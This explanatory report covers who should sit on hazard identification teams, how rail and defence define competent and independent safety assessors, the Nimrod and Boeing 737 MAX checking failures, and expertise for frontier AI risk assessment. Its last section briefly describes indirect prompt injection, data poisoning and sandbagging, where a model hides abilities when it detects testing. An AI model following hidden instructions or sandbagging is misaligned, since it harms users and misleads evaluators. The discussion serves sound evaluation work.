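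Seniority causes a different problem. Once the chief engineer has called a sensor reliable, a junior technician may decide that his doubt isn't worth mentioning. The leader can ask the technician first, or collect answers anonymously. Anonymity would do less for the platform supervisor at Eastern Doors, because she is the only person there who knows how passengers board, and the project director could easily guess who had written about the dog lead.

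*Human factors in the HAZOP process*, from Western Australia's Department of Commerce, warns that long, demanding technical discussions can tire a team. It recommends bringing written records of past incidents so that the team doesn't have to rely on memory. Shorter sessions might also help, but nine of the ten participants at the warfarin clinic complained that they had too little time. A leader may have to choose between tiring the team and leaving the study unfinished, unless the project manager agrees to more sessions.

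The clearest example of a leader's influence also comes from the clinic. Somebody in the FMEA group raised the danger that patients might not understand their treatment, which earlier safety work had identified as a central issue. It didn't fit the structure of the exercise, so the group "parked" it, and it never reached the final list. This happened even though the group included the right person to notice the hazard and the facilitators were experienced. The facilitators could have kept a list of parked topics and returned to it before the end, and Potts and colleagues recommend recording and reviewing issues that seem out of scope.

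### Why these studies don't isolate the leader

None of these comparisons measures how many more hazards a team finds under a better leader. Potts and colleagues deliberately used the same two facilitators for both groups. The Ministry's contractors had similar engineers, and the ASSURANCE teams differed in their methods as well as their people. Leaders could have a large effect that these studies would not have detected.

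There is some indirect support for judging an analysis by how people carried it out, and so for citing that process in a safety case. In *The quality assessment of safety analysis*, Rouhiainen (1990) developed a checklist for assessing how a safety analysis was done, tested it with parallel assessors and with records of incidents and accidents, and concluded that it could reveal deficiencies in the analysis. But staffing is at most one part of the process, so the result doesn't show how much a reviewer should infer from the leader's record.

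A direct test would give several matched teams the same system, method and number of hours, and randomly assign them experienced or inexperienced leaders. The researchers would combine all the teams' lists, add any hazards later revealed by incidents, and calculate the share each team had found. They would need many teams, because even similar ones can differ as much as the Ministry's contractors did halfway through. Finding that many is difficult in practice. The warfarin service, for example, had enough eligible staff for only two groups of five.

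Researchers could instead compare HAZOPs that companies have already done, but the companies may have run them differently. In *Hazard and Operability Study of Offshore Installations*, Rushton, Gowers and colleagues surveyed ten offshore operators and found that practice differed substantially from the classical method. A company with better leaders might also have better drawings, longer meetings or simpler equipment.

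Competitive defence contracts may offer a cheaper way to start. The Ministry already pays rival teams to analyse the same requirement, and Caseley and colleagues found that an experienced practitioner could match the clearly equivalent hazards very quickly. If the Ministry also recorded each leader's training and previous studies, it could compare results across many contracts. The leaders wouldn't be randomly assigned, but the comparison would at least be based on hazard counts rather than opinions.

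## How do rail and defence define a competent and independent safety assessor?

A hazard identification team works for the project, so rail and defence customers often want a second opinion from someone who doesn't, called an independent safety assessor (ISA). According to the British ISA Working Group's *Competency Framework for Independent Safety Assessors (ISAs)* (2013), an ISA judges whether a system's safety requirements are adequate and whether the system meets them, independently of anyone who designs, develops or operates it. On a train door project, the ISA might read the safety case, interview the engineers, sit in on a HAZOP and redo some of the calculations.

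But a reviewer who relies on the ISA's opinion has to ask whether the ISA knows enough and whether anyone could pressure them, just as with the original team. Both industries have written rules to answer this.

### How the role began

The role of independent safety assessor entered British defence in 1991, in an interim version of the Ministry of Defence standard Def Stan 00-56. Peter Froome and Robin Bloomfield of the safety consultancy Adelard were its main authors. In *Independent Safety Assessment of Safety Arguments*, Froome (2005) recalls that most defence projects at the time had no objective, independent opinion on safety.

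He and Bloomfield took their model from the nuclear industry, drawing on their experience in the health and safety department of the Central Electricity Generating Board during the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station. The Board ran power stations in England and Wales. Its health and safety department scrutinised safety independently of the operating side, at every level up to the board, and dealt with the nuclear regulator.

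The model for the ISA was therefore an in-house department that was independent through its reporting line and dealt with a regulator. Defence had no statutory regulator, so Froome and Bloomfield intended the ISA to scrutinise projects and do some of a regulator's work.

Their draft called this person an independent safety "assessor", but the steering committee changed the word to "auditor" late in the drafting, and Froome blames the change for confusion that has continued since. An auditor usually checks whether people did what their plan committed them to do, while an assessor judges whether the system is safe. For example, an auditor could confirm that Northern Doors held its HAZOP on the planned dates with the planned people and that every action was closed, whereas an assessor would ask why none of those people had worked on a platform.

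In defence, ISA still stands for "independent safety auditor", while in rail it stands for "independent safety assessor". Froome argues that an ISA has to both audit and assess, because safety is a property of the equipment and not of the process that produced it. He expects expert review and fresh analysis to take up most of an ISA's time.

How ISAs are appointed has changed more than their name. In 1991, Crown immunity protected the Ministry from prosecution and people saw safety as largely the contractor's responsibility, so Froome and Bloomfield expected the contractor to choose the ISA. The Ministry later lost that immunity and began to regulate its own safety wherever it was exempt from the law. By 2005 the Ministry's project team usually hired the ISA, although the contractor sometimes still did. Under the current standard, the Ministry appoints the ISA.

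### What the Ministry of Defence asks of its contractors

The current standard is the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), or Def Stan 00-056. In this edition, the Ministry changed every "should" in the requirements to "shall", whereas the HAZOP standard mostly uses "should" in its rules about people. These requirements bind a contractor through its contract. In the Part 2 guidance, the Ministry advises that the safety management clauses, including those on competence and audit, should always apply. A contractor can propose changes to them, but the Ministry has to agree.

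A defence contractor must ensure that competent individuals, teams or organisations carry out and manage every task that affects safety. It has to record the competence that each role needs, keep evidence that its people have it, and update that evidence when somebody leaves, arrives or changes jobs. It also has to confirm in the safety case that competent people hold the posts that affect safety.

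The evidence has to cover individuals, teams and organisations, and each kind can reveal something different. At Western Doors, the platform expert's record would show that he had been in the job for six weeks. At Northern Doors, the individual records would all look excellent, and only a record for the whole team would show that nobody knew about platforms. Evidence about an organisation might include an official approval. The Ministry's air sector, for instance, has approval schemes for companies that design or maintain aircraft, and a contractor can reuse the evidence it prepared for them.

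Competence requirements are harder to meet for new technology, since there may be no formal training in it yet. The Ministry still applies them, but contractors may rely more on transferable competence from related technologies and may seek outside advice. This is reasonable, because the alternative would be to ban anything new. However, somebody has to decide which technologies are closely enough related. The standard also requires contractors to consider failure modes that nobody has seen before, and experience with an older technology may be least useful there.

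The standard also distinguishes between the safety auditor the contractor appoints and the ISA, whom the Ministry appoints. The contractor's auditor checks that the contractor has carried out its safety management plan. This auditor can be an employee or an outsider, but must be independent of the parts of the company under audit. The ISA can also ask whether the plan was appropriate. If Northern Doors' plan called for a HAZOP with four control engineers, and four attended, the contractor's auditor would have nothing to report, but the ISA could still object to the plan.

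Not every project has an ISA, as the contractor only has to give an ISA reasonable access to its records "if one is appointed". The Ministry doesn't intend the standard to apply to contracts for ISA services, so the competence clause covers the contractor's people but not the ISA who judges them, and a buyer has to look elsewhere for requirements on the ISA's competence.

### How far away the assessor must be

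Most standards define independence as a distance on the organisation chart. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, uses three distances: an independent person, an independent department and an independent organisation. The distance increases with the safety integrity level, a grade from 1 to 4 for how dependable a safety function has to be. Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments* quotes the table from the 2010 edition, and Spalding, in *Independent Safety Assessment in the Railway Industry*, shows a version from British railway guidance. In plain words, the pattern is:

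| Integrity level | Independent person | Independent department | Independent organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | Enough | Not required | Not required |
| 2 | Sometimes enough | Sometimes required | Not required |
| 3 | Not enough | Sometimes enough | Sometimes required |
| 4 (highest) | Not enough | Not enough | Required |

For levels 2 and 3, the choice depends on the organisation and other factors.

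Engineers identify hazards before they assign an integrity level to any safety function. IEC (1998) therefore has a separate table for the early phases of a project, and some others, which bases the assessor's required independence on how bad the consequences could be.

Under both tables, a team that leaves the worst hazard off its list may also end up with the least independent assessor. Suppose Northern Doors never thinks of the dog lead, or of anything else that could drag a passenger along the platform. Its engineers might conclude that a door sensor failure would cause bruises at worst and assign it level 1. One independent colleague would then be enough to assess their work.

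The levels of independence are also less strict than they sound. Omron's *Is there any correlation between the level of independence required for functional safety assessment* quotes a passage from the standard that lets a company use its own staff as an "independent organisation" if they are separate from the developers in management and other resources. Other companies may have to hire an outsider even to meet the requirement for an independent person. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for a third edition. According to Genorma's *IEC 61508-1 ED3*, the new edition will contain more detailed requirements on competence and an annex on levels of independence.

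Froome thinks the distance matters less than whether it protects the ISA from pressure, and he offers two informal tests. The ISA should be sheltered, as far as practicable, from pressure to change their opinion, and a searching assessment should help the ISA's career rather than damage it.

The platform supervisor at Eastern Doors would fail both tests, because the project director controls her next contract. Froome's tests can also give different results from the table. An outside consultancy satisfies even the table's strictest row, but if Eastern Doors provides half of its income, a consultant who delays the door by four months may be less likely to be promoted. An in-house safety department whose head reports to the board and promotes people for finding problems might do better on Froome's tests.

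Froome's tests are hard to apply from outside the company. An organisation chart shows who an assessor reports to, but the effect of an honest report on its author's career usually becomes clear only afterwards. A buyer could at least ask what happened to the last assessor who gave the company an unfavourable report.

### The railway's assessment bodies

Two European standards shape the ISA's job on the railways. EN 50126 covers how a project manages reliability, availability, maintainability and safety. Under it, a project plans its independent safety assessment in the same phase as it analyses risks and sets up the hazard log, so the assessor can get involved early. EN 50129 covers signalling. Spalding quotes an early version, in which the purpose of the assessment is "to provide additional assurance that the necessary level of safety has been achieved".

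The standards for signalling and software set competence and independence requirements for the ISA. But they don't require the ISA to prove to anyone that it meets those requirements, as the European Union Agency for Railways' *Guidance on the independent assessment of CCS ICs* (2020) points out. A few countries have their own checks. Germany requires ISAs to have official accreditation or recognition. In the Nordic countries, according to SINTEF's *Independent Safety Assessment (ISA)*, the national safety authority approves the ISA separately for each assignment. SINTEF is a research organisation that itself works as an ISA.

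EU law created a second role, the assessment body, and made the check compulsory. According to Jovicic's *Explanatory Note on the CSM Assessment Body in Regulation (EU) N°402/2013*, when a railway company or manufacturer plans a significant change to the railway, an assessment body has to examine its risk assessment. The body normally needs accreditation from a national accreditation body, or recognition under an equivalent scheme. The national accreditor monitors the assessment body and can suspend it, and accreditors from other countries check the national accreditor.

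In return, other EU countries must accept the body's report without repeating the work. An unaccredited ISA's report doesn't have this status, because the reader would first have to check the ISA. Under the 2019 signalling rules, companies that worked on the European train control system had to use an assessment body instead of an ordinary ISA.

The accreditation follows ISO/IEC 17020, a general standard for inspection bodies, which defines three types of independence. A type A body is fully independent. A type B body belongs to a company and works only for that company. A type C body can also be in-house, but it may assess other companies' projects too. All three must be independent of the design, risk assessment, manufacture, operation and maintenance of the system they assess, and free of financial pressure that could affect their judgement.

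Railways don't require a type A assessor. Jovicic explains that some technical fields have so few experts that a company can't always find one outside. In those cases, under the rules, technical competence "may be preferred to full independence". The assessor still has to be independent of the particular system, so the designer of a door can't assess that door.

The assessment body also examines the people who identified the hazards. It needs a description of the competencies of the experts who worked on the risk assessment, and it looks for signs that the company assigned too few qualified people. Jovicic tells assessors to pay particular attention to how the company searched for hazards. Assessors check selected areas, choosing those they consider most dangerous regardless of the company's own ranking, and follow the work there from beginning to end. They needn't reveal their strategy in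 detail, because the company might then concentrate its efforts on the areas they plan to examine.

The rail scheme has two weaknesses. The company decides whether its change is significant, and the assessment body doesn't review that decision. The company also usually chooses the assessment body, though from a list of bodies that someone else has checked. Defence protects the assessor's role differently, by having the customer appoint the ISA.

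### How people judge an assessor's competence

Froome divides an ISA's competence into three kinds. Technical competence includes safety methods such as HAZOP, as well as knowledge of the industry and technology. Auditing competence is the ability to collect evidence, follow up signs of trouble and reach a judgement. Behavioural competence includes integrity, interviewing skill and the ability to talk to people at every level of the company. Froome includes behavioural competence because the job is stressful, especially when a project is in trouble and short of time and money.

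The ISA Working Group, which several British engineering bodies support, uses a similar scheme. It puts auditing under technical skills and makes knowledge of the industry a category of its own. Under behaviour, it lists resisting inappropriate influence, and recognising and acting on threats to one's independence. This makes independence partly a personal skill. Two ISAs with the same position in an organisation could respond differently when a project director presses them to change a report.

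Yet the Working Group notes that buyers don't usually specify behavioural competence when they hire an ISA. The Group leaves this mostly to the ISA's employer. So the contract may never mention the ability to withstand pressure, even though the buyer is paying for an opinion that won't change under it.

The framework's three levels of ability come from an older British scheme. A supervised practitioner needs oversight, while a practitioner can work alone. An expert understands why people do things in a certain way, knows how systems have failed in the past, and can work in novel situations. An ISA can support a claim to competence with past projects, courses that included an exam, peer-reviewed reports, or work on standards and safety committees. The Working Group considers training useful evidence but insufficient by itself.

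This evidence is easy to check, but most of it shows only that a person took part in something. An ISA may have assessed ten projects and overlooked something important in each. The number of serious hazards the ISA found that the project team had missed would be a more direct measure of competence, but the framework doesn't require it. That measure would also be imperfect, because an ISA who worked only with excellent teams would have little to find.

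The Working Group wants buyers to be more rigorous when a failure would be worse or a design is new or untried. Evidence of competence is likely to be scarcest for new designs, because few people can have a record with them. The Working Group also refers readers to guidance that the value of a skill in a new job depends heavily on context, even when the two jobs look alike. A defence contractor that relies on transferable competence would need to explain why the skill transfers. Fifteen years of assessing lift doors, for example, might teach someone a lot about sensors and motors but very little about crowds on platforms.

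In 2005, Froome described three ways to establish an ISA's competence: the ISA presents their own case, their employer assesses them, or a third party does. Britain had only one third-party scheme, with very few people registered, so he expected projects to rely on the employer's assessment and the ISA's own evidence. Network Rail, which runs most of Britain's railway infrastructure, had a scheme in which ISA companies rated their own staff and Network Rail then audited the ratings. Spalding, who worked for an ISA company, listed complaints that the scheme's categories were open to interpretation and might not match what businesses needed.

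A buyer who does the checking also needs to be competent. The Working Group suggests that a buyer who isn't should bring in a safety adviser, but then someone has to judge the adviser's competence. If the buyer trusts the accreditor, accreditation removes the need for further checks.

Few people could be expert in HAZOP, software, human behaviour and train doors all at once. Froome prefers a team of assessors for most projects, with a leader who can coordinate the specialists. As with a hazard identification team, the group as a whole must have the necessary competence.

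### Advice, rivals and overruled opinions

Suppose an ISA notices that Eastern Doors' sensor can't detect a thin dog lead, and recommends a better one. If Eastern Doors fits it, the ISA will later have to judge their own suggestion, and may be slow to see what is wrong with it. Spalding therefore tells ISAs to report concerns without proposing solutions. Jovicic rules out advice on which technology to use or how to reduce a specific hazard, but allows general advice that would suit any similar project.

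Froome largely agrees, but thinks it unhelpful for an ISA to call something unacceptable without explaining why. A contractor will sometimes ask the ISA to rewrite a weak part of the safety documents. The ISA should refuse, but can point to published guidance or a similar project. This protects the ISA's judgement, but the person who understands the problem best may have to watch the contractor try two bad solutions before finding a good one.

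An ISA can still look for missing hazards despite the restriction on solutions. Spalding's company identifies risks itself, for instance through structured brainstorms, and looks for any the project may have missed. The result resembles the second hazard list in the Ministry's experiment with two contractors, and here too both parties may miss the same hazards. The team may also search less carefully if it expects the ISA to fill the gaps. If the ISA does fill them, nobody independent is left to check its additions.

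Domain knowledge can also conflict with independence, because the people who know most about train doors often work for companies that make them. Froome argues that a contractor may refuse an ISA from a competitor, even one who signs a confidentiality agreement, because the ISA can't forget what they have seen and might accidentally reveal it. He accepts that the contractor and its customer may then struggle to find an ISA with the right experience. The railway's type C bodies offer another solution by allowing an in-house expert, who has the knowledge but is less independent. A team could pair this expert with a neutral leader who questions the expert's conclusions, although the leader would need to know enough to ask good questions.

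The project usually pays the ISA and is entitled to check that it gets value for money. Froome sees two risks in this. An ISA who senses that the project resents the assessment may stop pursuing awkward issues, and a project may keep a useless ISA because dismissing one looks like interference. He recommends judging ISAs by how much of the safety argument they have examined. This is fairer than judging them by whether the project liked their conclusions, but it doesn't measure how well they examined each part.

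Finally, an ISA can't stop a project. Froome explains that the Ministry's project team accepts full responsibility for safety and may overrule the ISA. On the railways, a company can likewise reject the assessment body's conclusions and declare that it has the risks under control. This arrangement makes sense because if the ISA had a veto, the project might start to treat safety as the ISA's responsibility, even though the project's engineers know the system much better than the ISA does.

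Overruling an ISA leaves a record. A railway company has to justify its disagreement in writing, and the assessment body's final report lists every issue on which they still disagree. In defence, according to Froome, the ISA has both the right and the duty to take serious unresolved concerns to the safety authorities. If the director of Eastern Doors decides that passengers with dogs are responsible for their own safety, he can still ship the door on time, but the dog-lead hazard has to stay on record.

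## Why did independent checking fail for the Nimrod aircraft and the Boeing 737 MAX?

An independent assessor can help only by examining the work and reporting what is wrong with it. Experienced organisations analysed the safety of the Nimrod and the Boeing 737 MAX, and other people were responsible for checking that analysis, but both aircraft still flew with fatal hazards. An adviser on the Nimrod approved reports without reading them. At Boeing, several of the people who were supposed to check the design for the regulator knew about a danger but apparently never told the regulator.

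### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people aboard died. The Independent reported that a military board of inquiry had found that leaking fuel touched a hot-air pipe. The government then asked Charles Haddon-Cave, an aviation lawyer, to investigate the wider causes, and he published his findings in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

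The Nimrod already had a safety case, which should have dealt with hazards like this one. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces part of Haddon-Cave's summary. According to that summary, the manufacturer, BAE Systems, and the customer, the Ministry of Defence, wrote the safety case between 2001 and 2005. BAE Systems did the first two phases and the ministry's Nimrod project team did the third. QinetiQ, an outside defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

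Haddon-Cave called the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" that missed the key dangers. It had taken nearly four years and cost over £400,000. In a passage quoted in the London Review of Books article *Normalisation of Deviance*, he blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

Thirty years of service provides little evidence about rare hazards. If a hazard destroys one aircraft in the fleet every 50 years on average, the chance of seeing no such accident in 30 years is e^(−30/50), or about 55%. The Nimrod had also changed during those years. British Aerospace, which later became part of BAE Systems, added a cooling system in about 1979 and permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. The refuelling equipment had therefore been in place for only about 12 years when work on the safety case began. BAE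 Systems was also partly judging its own earlier designs.

In November 2004, a cooling-system duct burst on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call". The safety case was still four months from completion, which left time to reconsider the hot-air system.

Yet the Ministry and QinetiQ may have thought that BAE Systems was dealing with this system. Haddon-Cave found that in 2004 the company gave them a "misleading impression" about its assessment of the hot-air pipes, according to an archived press report, News Sniffer's *RAF Nimrod air crash investigation delivers devastating verdict*. He also found that the company had rushed the work and cut corners.

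### What the Nimrod's independent adviser did

A careful independent adviser might have noticed the problem by reading the reports behind BAE Systems' assurances. But according to The Independent's *10 named and shamed over Nimrod crash*, one adviser on the project either signed off BAE Systems' reports without reading them or approved the sign-off. Haddon-Cave concluded that the adviser had given no real independent assurance. He also found that QinetiQ's technical assurance manager had failed in his job of making sure the company signed off only what it should.

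The Ministry contracted the work out to BAE Systems and accepted the result with little challenge, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*. Haddon-Cave complained that neither the Ministry nor QinetiQ had asked "some intelligent questions".

QinetiQ was a separate company, so it would have met the strictest organisational test of independence. The published criticisms don't show that anyone pressured its staff to approve the work. Approving a report without reading it is mainly a failure of conduct, which is part of competence. An adviser from a more independent company would have done no better if they hadn't read the report either.

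BAE Systems failed on both competence and independence, because it did the work badly and had an interest in appearing to have finished it. There is less evidence about team composition. More people might not have helped if they also believed the aircraft was safe anyway. But Haddon-Cave recommended that future safety cases be "home-grown", one of six principles listed in Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'*. This presumably means the people who run and maintain a system should help write its safety case, instead of buying one from a contractor.

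A reviewer who knew little about aircraft could have found some of these problems before the accident. They could have asked QinetiQ for its written comments on each BAE Systems report, because someone who reads a long technical report nearly always has questions about it. They could also have picked the hot-air pipes from the hazard list and asked to see the finished assessment. After November 2004, they could have asked what had changed in the safety case because of the burst duct.

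In a statement published by WiredGov, Defence Secretary Bob Ainsworth apologised on behalf of the Ministry and the RAF. The Ministry also moved two RAF officers to posts with no role in safety. In the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230*, one of the companies involved admitted that it had failed to apply its internal procedures properly and apologised "unreservedly". Haddon-Cave, however, described BAE Systems as "a company in denial" throughout his review.

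### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

Two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people on board. In both crashes, a faulty sensor set off software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down repeatedly until the pilots could no longer regain control.

Two official inquiries examined how the 737 MAX had gained approval. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) convened the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation authorities and NASA, which published *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). Democratic staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The House report is more openly critical, but it draws on internal Boeing emails and interviews with the managers involved.

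US law lets the FAA delegate parts of its work to qualified private people. Under this arrangement, some Boeing employees approved designs on the FAA's behalf, a bit like the in-house assessment bodies on the railways.

Most aviation authorities delegate in this way because manufacturers employ so many of the experts. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that extensive delegation doesn't by itself compromise safety if the regulator stays closely involved. But Boeing's delegated organisation had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office overseeing it had 45, including 24 engineers. Only two technical staff covered each Boeing aircraft programme, and some of them were new to the work. The FAA initially kept responsibility for safety documents related to MCAS, then delegated that to Boeing too.

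### Four seconds to respond

Boeing added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled. The software moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail that raises or lowers the nose. It relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

Boeing's engineers had considered the hazard that MCAS might activate when it shouldn't. They classed an MCAS failure as "hazardous", which required a probability of no more than one in ten million. To meet this target, they multiplied the chance that the system would fail by a one-in-a-thousand chance that the aircraft would be in the relevant part of its flight range, so the system itself needed a failure probability of no more than one in ten thousand. The joint panel objected that this approach wasn't standard and that the one-in-a-thousand figure came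 from guidance on choosing flight tests.

The judgement about severity also depended on how quickly the pilots would respond. Boeing assumed they would need one second to recognise the problem and three to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser 0.27 degrees per second, so in four seconds the stabiliser would move 1.08 degrees, which the pilots should be able to correct. If they took nine seconds, it would move about 2.4 degrees.

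The joint panel found no studies to support the FAA's guidance on these response times. The guidance was written for test pilots, who know which failure is coming and what to do. A NASA study of airline pilots had found much longer response times, even when the pilots expected the event.

Boeing also had evidence against the assumption. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS and described the result as "catastrophic". According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, this finding appeared in at least six internal Boeing documents between 2015 and 2018. At least four delegates knew about it, and the committee's staff found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.

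Boeing also assumed that repeated MCAS activations would be no worse than one, because the crew would correct the aircraft after each. In June 2016, after MCAS had worked against a pilot during a test flight, an engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague replied that he didn't think so, except that a pilot might fight the system and end up far out of trim. Something close to this happened in both crashes, and MCAS activated more than 20 times on the Indonesian flight.

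Boeing's analysis of sensor failures also covered only the worst combination its engineers could think of, in which the aircraft lost one sensor and the other gave false readings. They had already rated this as catastrophic, so they didn't revise the analysis when Boeing added MCAS. Considering only the worst case can hide a simpler and much more likely failure. Here, the engineers never worked through what MCAS would do if a single sensor gave false readings.

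### Specialists with part of the picture

MCAS originally operated only at high speed. In March 2016, Boeing's managers approved a redesign that gave it more power to move the stabiliser at low speed. The company didn't update its safety assessment, because its engineers still considered high speed the critical case. The two inquiries found that several people made decisions about MCAS, or had to fly with it, without important information:

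| Who | What they had to do | What they didn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's chief project engineer | Approve the redesign | MCAS used one sensor and could activate repeatedly, and a test pilot had taken over ten seconds to respond |
| FAA officials responsible for the pilots' manual | Decide whether to remove MCAS from it | Boeing had approved the redesign hours earlier |
| The FAA board that assessed training | Decide what training pilots needed | What MCAS did in full |
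| Airline pilots | Respond if MCAS went wrong | MCAS existed |

The chief project engineer told the committee's staff that he had relied on the advice of the programme's engineers. Some FAA staff had heard about MCAS, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had scattered the details across many documents and groups. The panel believed that FAA specialists who had all the details would probably have asked for further analysis and brought about a safer design.

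Some of this fragmentation was deliberate. In 2013, Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. They warned in their notes that calling it a new function might have "a greater certification and training impact". A delegate agreed to the plan.

The FAA also had very few specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Boeing relied heavily on its test pilots to judge how systems would work together, but they were not typical of the airline pilots who would fly the aircraft. The joint panel itself lacked expertise in maintenance training, which was part of its remit, so it said it couldn't reach a conclusion on that subject.

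### Pressure on the delegates

Boeing surveyed its delegates in 2016, and a whistleblower later gave the results to the House committee. Of those who responded, 39% perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The respondents may not have been typical, but the FAA's oversight office also found undue pressure when it interviewed delegates, and the joint panel reported signs of it.

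Boeing's procedures made it harder for delegates to speak to the FAA. A delegate with a concern first had to try to resolve it inside the company's delegated organisation. Boeing allowed direct contact with the FAA only on technical questions about the agency's documented methods, and the delegate then had to give the delegated organisation a summary of the conversation. A delegate who feared reprisals could therefore hardly raise a problem discreetly.

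Boeing had agreed to give Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on each MAX if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737. Southwest had ordered 200 aircraft and could buy 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million. Managers also kept a countdown clock in a conference room. The programme's former general manager called it an "excitement generator", but acknowledged that it reminded staff of the schedule.

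In a draft 2020 survey of staff at the FAA, the regulator, 49% of respondents believed that the agency wouldn't address safety concerns, and 34% gave fear of retribution as one reason colleagues didn't report them. The House committee's staff also found that FAA managers had overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour, including on lightning protection for another aircraft, the 787.

### What failed at Boeing, and who could have noticed

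Boeing's delegates were competent enough to see much of the danger. One asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, and one raised concerns about faulty sensor readings after the 2016 test flight. Boeing colleagues, particularly test pilots, discounted the later concerns. The checking failed mainly because of a lack of independence and poor team composition. The delegates reported through the company they were checking, and too few people understood how ordinary pilots would react.

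The survey can't show that pressure kept any particular delegate silent. The four who knew about the ten-second result may have feared the consequences of reporting it, or thought that telling the FAA wasn't their job. Boeing said that it had no duty to share the documents containing the result, and the committee's staff accepted that delegates had not always broken FAA rules when they failed to inform the agency.

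A reviewer could have spotted several warning signs before the FAA approved the aircraft in March 2017. Boeing had analysed version C of the MCAS requirements, but the approved aircraft used version E, so comparing the two versions would have shown that the safety assessment was out of date. The reviewer could have asked for evidence that airline pilots respond within four seconds. They could also have asked whether the delegates felt free to speak, since Boeing had written up its survey in November 2016.

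Boeing and the FAA suggested that the 737 MAX's certification had complied with the regulations. The committee's staff replied that if a compliant model could crash twice in five months, the regulations needed fixing. However, the FAA's acting head, Dan Elwell, acknowledged in 2019 that MCAS should have been classed as safety-critical.

When the House report came out, the committee's chair said he would soon propose changes to the law, according to Raw Story's *US House probe of 737 MAX finds 'disturbing pattern' of Boeing failures* (2020). Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each delegate a maker of large airliners selects, and the company's supervisors may not interfere with the delegates' work. Manufacturers must also tell the FAA about systems that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from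 the crew. But the delegates still work for the manufacturer, and a ban on interference does little for someone who stays silent because they expect speaking up to hurt their career.

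## What expertise does hazard identification for frontier AI need?

At Boeing, many people understood the software, but too few understood how ordinary pilots would react to it. Choosing a team is even harder for a frontier AI model, because people can use the model for almost anything and no small group has expertise that broad.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; cyberattacks; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation of people. Signatories must also consider other harms, such as discrimination and damage to public mental health. A team would therefore need to know about biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, the internals of machine-learning models, and social harms.

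### Biology and chemistry

A biologist who has worked in a laboratory knows where experiments go wrong. If an AI model gives a beginner instructions for growing a virus, a computer scientist might see a fluent, detailed answer and record a serious hazard, while a biologist might notice that one material is wrong and the procedure would fail. The biologist might also recognize the hazard in a vague answer that includes the one step where beginners usually fail.

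Beginners may not be able to check an AI model's answers. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave laboratory novices access to AI models, which often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials. These novices requested their first materials sooner than a comparison group without AI, but were about as likely to request the right ones.

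Someone can be skilled in the laboratory but know little about attackers. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts, of whom 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and the others had only one. Estimating the risk of an attack also takes other skills. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* converts test results into risk estimates using historical cases and forecasting, which few biologists study. Chemistry probably needs its own specialist, since a virologist may know very little about toxic gases.

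A doctorate, published experiments and recent laboratory work are good evidence of competence in biology, and a reviewer can easily check them. They don't show that a person can judge how much an AI model would help somebody else do biology.

### Cybersecurity

A security specialist has to consider both how attackers could use a model and how they could attack it. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) gives AI its own guidance partly because AI has security risks that other software doesn't. One is data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with a model's training data. Another is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document and the model follows them as if they came from its user.

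An engineer who has only secured ordinary software might check who can log in to an AI agent and what each user may do. Those checks would miss an attacker who never logs in but puts hostile content on a web page the agent reads. A specialist in attacks on AI would ask what happens when the agent reads such content.

Ziosi and colleagues write that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. They consider the methods for doing so immature, especially when a model's abilities depend on the tools people connect to it.

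A security specialist's track record can be unusually good evidence of skill. If a specialist reports a flaw and the software's owner fixes it, a reviewer has evidence that the specialist found a real problem that the owner had missed. Some professional certificates also require candidates to break into test computers. However, a candidate could pass such an exam without ever seeing a model follow a hidden instruction, so the reviewer should ask which flaws the specialist has found in AI systems.

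### The internals of machine-learning models

A machine-learning specialist knows why a model might look safer in a test than it is. The testers may have given it too little time, poor instructions or the wrong tools. The model may also hide its abilities when it detects that it is being tested, and researchers call this sandbagging.

For example, suppose a model solves a hard biology problem in 30% of attempts, a rate a biologist might reasonably call unreliable. If an attacker can try five times and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. Testers call this probability pass@5, and the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes its use in companies' weapons-related tests.

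The 83% matters only if the attacker can recognise the right answer among the five. A machine-learning specialist can calculate the number, but it takes a biologist to judge whether a beginner could pick out the working procedure, so the two need to talk to each other.

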